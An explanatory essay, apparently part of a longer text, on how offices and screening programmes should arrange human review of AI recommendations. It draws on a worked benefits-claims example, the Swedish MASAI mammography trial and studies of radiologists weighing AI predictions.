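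People and AI agreed more than their accuracies alone would explain, and in five of the six sets people agreed with one another even more. A second person therefore tends to repeat the first person's mistake, so that the two outvote an AI that was right. The 90% in the running example looks optimistic for this reason, since the second caseworker may have the same training as the first and miss the same things.

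Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had already given, so nobody knew they were settling a dispute. A real second caseworker would know, and might therefore look harder or side with her colleague. Breast screening offers some evidence from practice. Many programmes already have two radiologists read each scan independently and may hold a consensus conference, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, an AI also read the scans. The radiologists did not see its results, and a scan with a high enough AI score went to the conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist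 plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

The office can also design the system to favour the kind of error it minds less. If the AI recommends refusal only when it is very confident, most of its answers will be "grant", and a refusal will usually need two caseworkers to agree. An AI that recommends refusal more readily would have the opposite effect.

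### Routing claims to people

Examining disagreements still requires a person to judge all 10,000 claims. Routing avoids this by using the system or a fixed rule to select which cases a person sees.

Suppose the AI gives a confidence level with each recommendation, and the careful caseworker reviews only the 2,000 claims with the lowest confidence. If these contain 350 of the AI's 500 errors, he corrects 140 of them and wrongly changes about 17 right recommendations. This leaves about 377 errors after 200 hours of work, compared with 395 after 1,000 hours if he reviews everything. Reviewing only the 2,000 claims gives a slightly better result because, on the other 8,000, he would have corrected 60 errors and added about 79.

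No caseworker sees the other 150 errors, because the AI made them with high confidence. Some of these errors may follow a pattern. If nearly every $2,400 deposit in the training data was wages, the AI could classify the woman's insurance payment as wages with 99% confidence and refuse her claim without a caseworker seeing it. Caseworkers would have no chance to notice the pattern, because they see only the claims on which the AI has low confidence.

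The value of routing depends on how well the AI's confidence levels predict its mistakes. If the two were unrelated, the 2,000 claims would contain only 100 errors, and 200 hours of review would reduce the total from 500 to 479. The office can guard against this by auditing a random sample of the claims on which the AI was confident. It can also add a rule that doesn't depend on confidence, such as sending every recommended refusal to a caseworker. In the EU it may have to add such a rule, since a decision that no person sees is solely automated and falls under Article 22 of the GDPR.

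### The MASAI trial

MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, tested a more cautious kind of routing. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI gave each scan in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. At least one radiologist therefore still read every scan in the AI group, including any that the AI had confidently misjudged.

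That radiologist knew the score before starting. The researchers wanted this because a reader who knows that cancer is rare among low-scoring scans should raise fewer false alarms. Knowing the score could also make the reader less likely to find a cancer that the AI had missed. The radiologist saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas only after finishing a first reading.

The radiologists used their own judgment as well as the AI's scores. The researchers had told them to recall the women with the highest scores, about 1.2% of the group, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

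| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The trial used this outcome because finding more cancers at screening would be less reassuring if the single readers had also missed more.

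*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of 1.18 narrowly rules out an increase of more than 20%, which was the trial's aim. The difference between 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces "fewer missed cancer cases".

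Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, but these percentages need care because the totals differ. Cancers found at screening and interval cancers together numbered 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Some of the 65 extra cancers would probably otherwise have been found after the trial's follow-up, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, which would make them overdiagnoses, and chance could explain part of the gap. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

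MASAI is good evidence that this whole procedure can replace double reading in a programme like Sweden's. The trial used one AI product, and it cannot separate the effect of routing from the effect of the scores and marks that the radiologists saw.

### How radiologists misweigh an AI's prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, investigated whether radiologists should see an AI's prediction. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also received the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimated probability of each disease, both or neither. The AI's estimates were based only on the X-ray. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

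The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, which helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how a person combines two sources of evidence. It uses odds, so a probability of 75% becomes 3 to 1. In simplified form,

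log(final odds) = *v* × log(own odds) + *u* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if not, given what the radiologist already knows. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *u* and *v* both equal to 1. The radiologists' *u* was smaller than their *v*, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading.

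They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if the patient has the disease as if they don't. If the prediction were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 12 to 1, or 92%. If the AI has only picked up the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing and the odds should stay at 3 to 1. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent but also gives it half the proper weight ends up at 6 to 1, or 86%.

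In this model, a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight only loses some of its benefit. Counting the same evidence twice is worse, because it can make her less accurate than she would be without the AI.

The finding that radiologists underweight AI is compatible with the experiments in which people followed wrong advice. A person can give an accurate AI too little weight over hundreds of cases and still follow it on some of the cases where it is wrong. The studies also differed in design, since many of those experiments planted errors, while these radiologists saw an AI's actual predictions.

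Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should diagnose each patient, taking into account the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who did not see the AI's prediction. Many more patients would have been assigned to a radiologist using AI if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, so better training might change these assignments.

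The study derived this allocation from the experiment's data and did not test it in a hospital. The AI dates from 2019, and a newer one would probably handle a different share of the cases. Radiologists might also work differently if they knew they were receiving only cases the AI could not settle.

Withholding the AI's advice on some cases can affect whether people accept its advice on others. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. When the AI sometimes withheld advice, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice it gave, while those who did not tended to accept less. All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. With a less reliable AI, people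 who accepted more advice could also accept more bad advice.

### What to find out before choosing

An office should first compare the AI's accuracy with that of its staff on its own cases, which it can do in shadow mode. If the AI is far more accurate, the break-even condition is hard to meet, and reviewing everything may add errors, as Schlicker and colleagues found while their heart-sound AI was working well. If the staff are far more accurate, they should decide for themselves and consult the AI when they choose, although TRICORDER suggests that many will stop consulting it. Examining disagreements is most promising when the AI and staff are about equally accurate and make different mistakes.

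The comparison needs repeating because people change how they use an AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists during the introduction of an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was reliable, or begun to check it less.

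Average accuracy can hide cases where the person has information that the AI lacks. The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, and the call screeners in Allegheny County could recognise some wrong scores from the county's records. A reviewer who has only the AI's information can add much less, so mandatory review makes most sense for cases like these, if the reviewer receives the extra information and has time to use it.

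The office also has to consider whether it can undo the harm from a mistake. Logs and audits reveal errors after they have taken effect, which is good enough if a correction the following week would undo the harm. If it wouldn't, someone has to catch the error before the decision takes effect, even if that causes some delay.

When there are too many claims for staff to check each one carefully, a rushed check of all of them can be worse than none. The office should therefore have staff review the claims where review does the most good and leave the others to the AI or a sample audit.

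Finally, the office should ask whether it will ever learn the right answers to its cases. If it will learn them soon and for every case, a log is enough to measure how well the AI and the staff perform, and the office can correct a poor choice of arrangement within weeks. If it will never learn them, it has to establish them through blind audits or planted cases, and should budget for these from the start.

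### Three decisions compared

These considerations lead to different arrangements for a benefits refusal, a screening scan and a routine check that a form is complete.

| | Benefits refusal | Screening scan | Form check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | AI overall, but it is often wrong about refusals | Depends on the AI and the radiologist | AI |
| Information the AI lacks | Often, from documents or a phone call | Sometimes, such as symptoms | Rarely |
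| Can the harm be undone? | Only in part | Often not, if a cancer is missed | Usually |
| Volume | High | High, with too few radiologists | Very high |
| Is the outcome learned? | Rarely, if the refusal was wrong | Partly, over about two years | Usually within days |
| Suitable arrangement | A person decides every proposed refusal | One radiologist for each scan, two for the riskiest | AI with a log and sample audits |

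The running benefits example has so far counted a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad. Suppose instead that a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm. As before, the AI recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 200 are wrong, and 9,000 payments, of which 300 are wrong. The next table gives 5 points for each wrongful refusal and 1 for each wrongful payment.

| What the careful caseworker does | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Total errors | Harm points | Hours |
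|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 300 | 500 | 1,300 | 0 |
| Reviews every recommendation | 207 | 188 | 395 | 1,223 | 1,000 |
| Reviews only the refusals | 120 | 308 | 428 | 908 | 100 |
| Judges those 1,000 claims without seeing the recommendation | 30 | 420 | 450 | 570 | 100 |

Reviewing everything gives the fewest errors but does little to reduce harm, because the caseworker turns 87 correct payments into wrongful refusals. Reviewing only the refusals does less harm and takes a tenth of the time. The last row is based on the optimistic assumption that he is right about 85% of these claims and that his mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Even so, refusing a claim only when the AI and a caseworker separately decide to refuse it looks like the best protection for people such as the woman with the insurance payment.

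A reviewer who received only proposed refusals could guess the AI's recommendation. To prevent this, the office could mix in 300 randomly chosen claims that the AI recommended paying, which would take another 30 hours of work. The reviewer could then not be certain what the AI had recommended on any claim, and his answers on the 300 would serve as a first check for wrongful payments.

For screening scans, an arrangement like MASAI's has the best evidence. A radiologist should still read every scan, partly because some relevant information, such as symptoms, is not in the image. In the AI group, about 15% of the women radiologists recalled had reported symptoms. Letting the AI clear scans scored 1 to 9 on its own would have avoided roughly another 49,000 readings, but MASAI provides no evidence that this would be safe. A programme with a different AI should first run it in shadow mode, and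 afterwards keep matching its logs to the cancer registry to count interval cancers.

The form check is a much simpler decision. Suppose an AI checks for a signature, a date and all the pages, and is right 99% of the time. A caseworker who checked its work would have no extra information, and with an AI this accurate, even the careful caseworker would create more mistakes than he corrected. If the AI wrongly reports a missing page, the claimant can point out the mistake, and if it overlooks one, the next caseworker will probably notice. The office can let the AI do the check, log the results and audit a sample. A person should still look at a claim before the office closes it as incomplete, because a mistake about a missing page would then have the same effect as a wrongful refusal.
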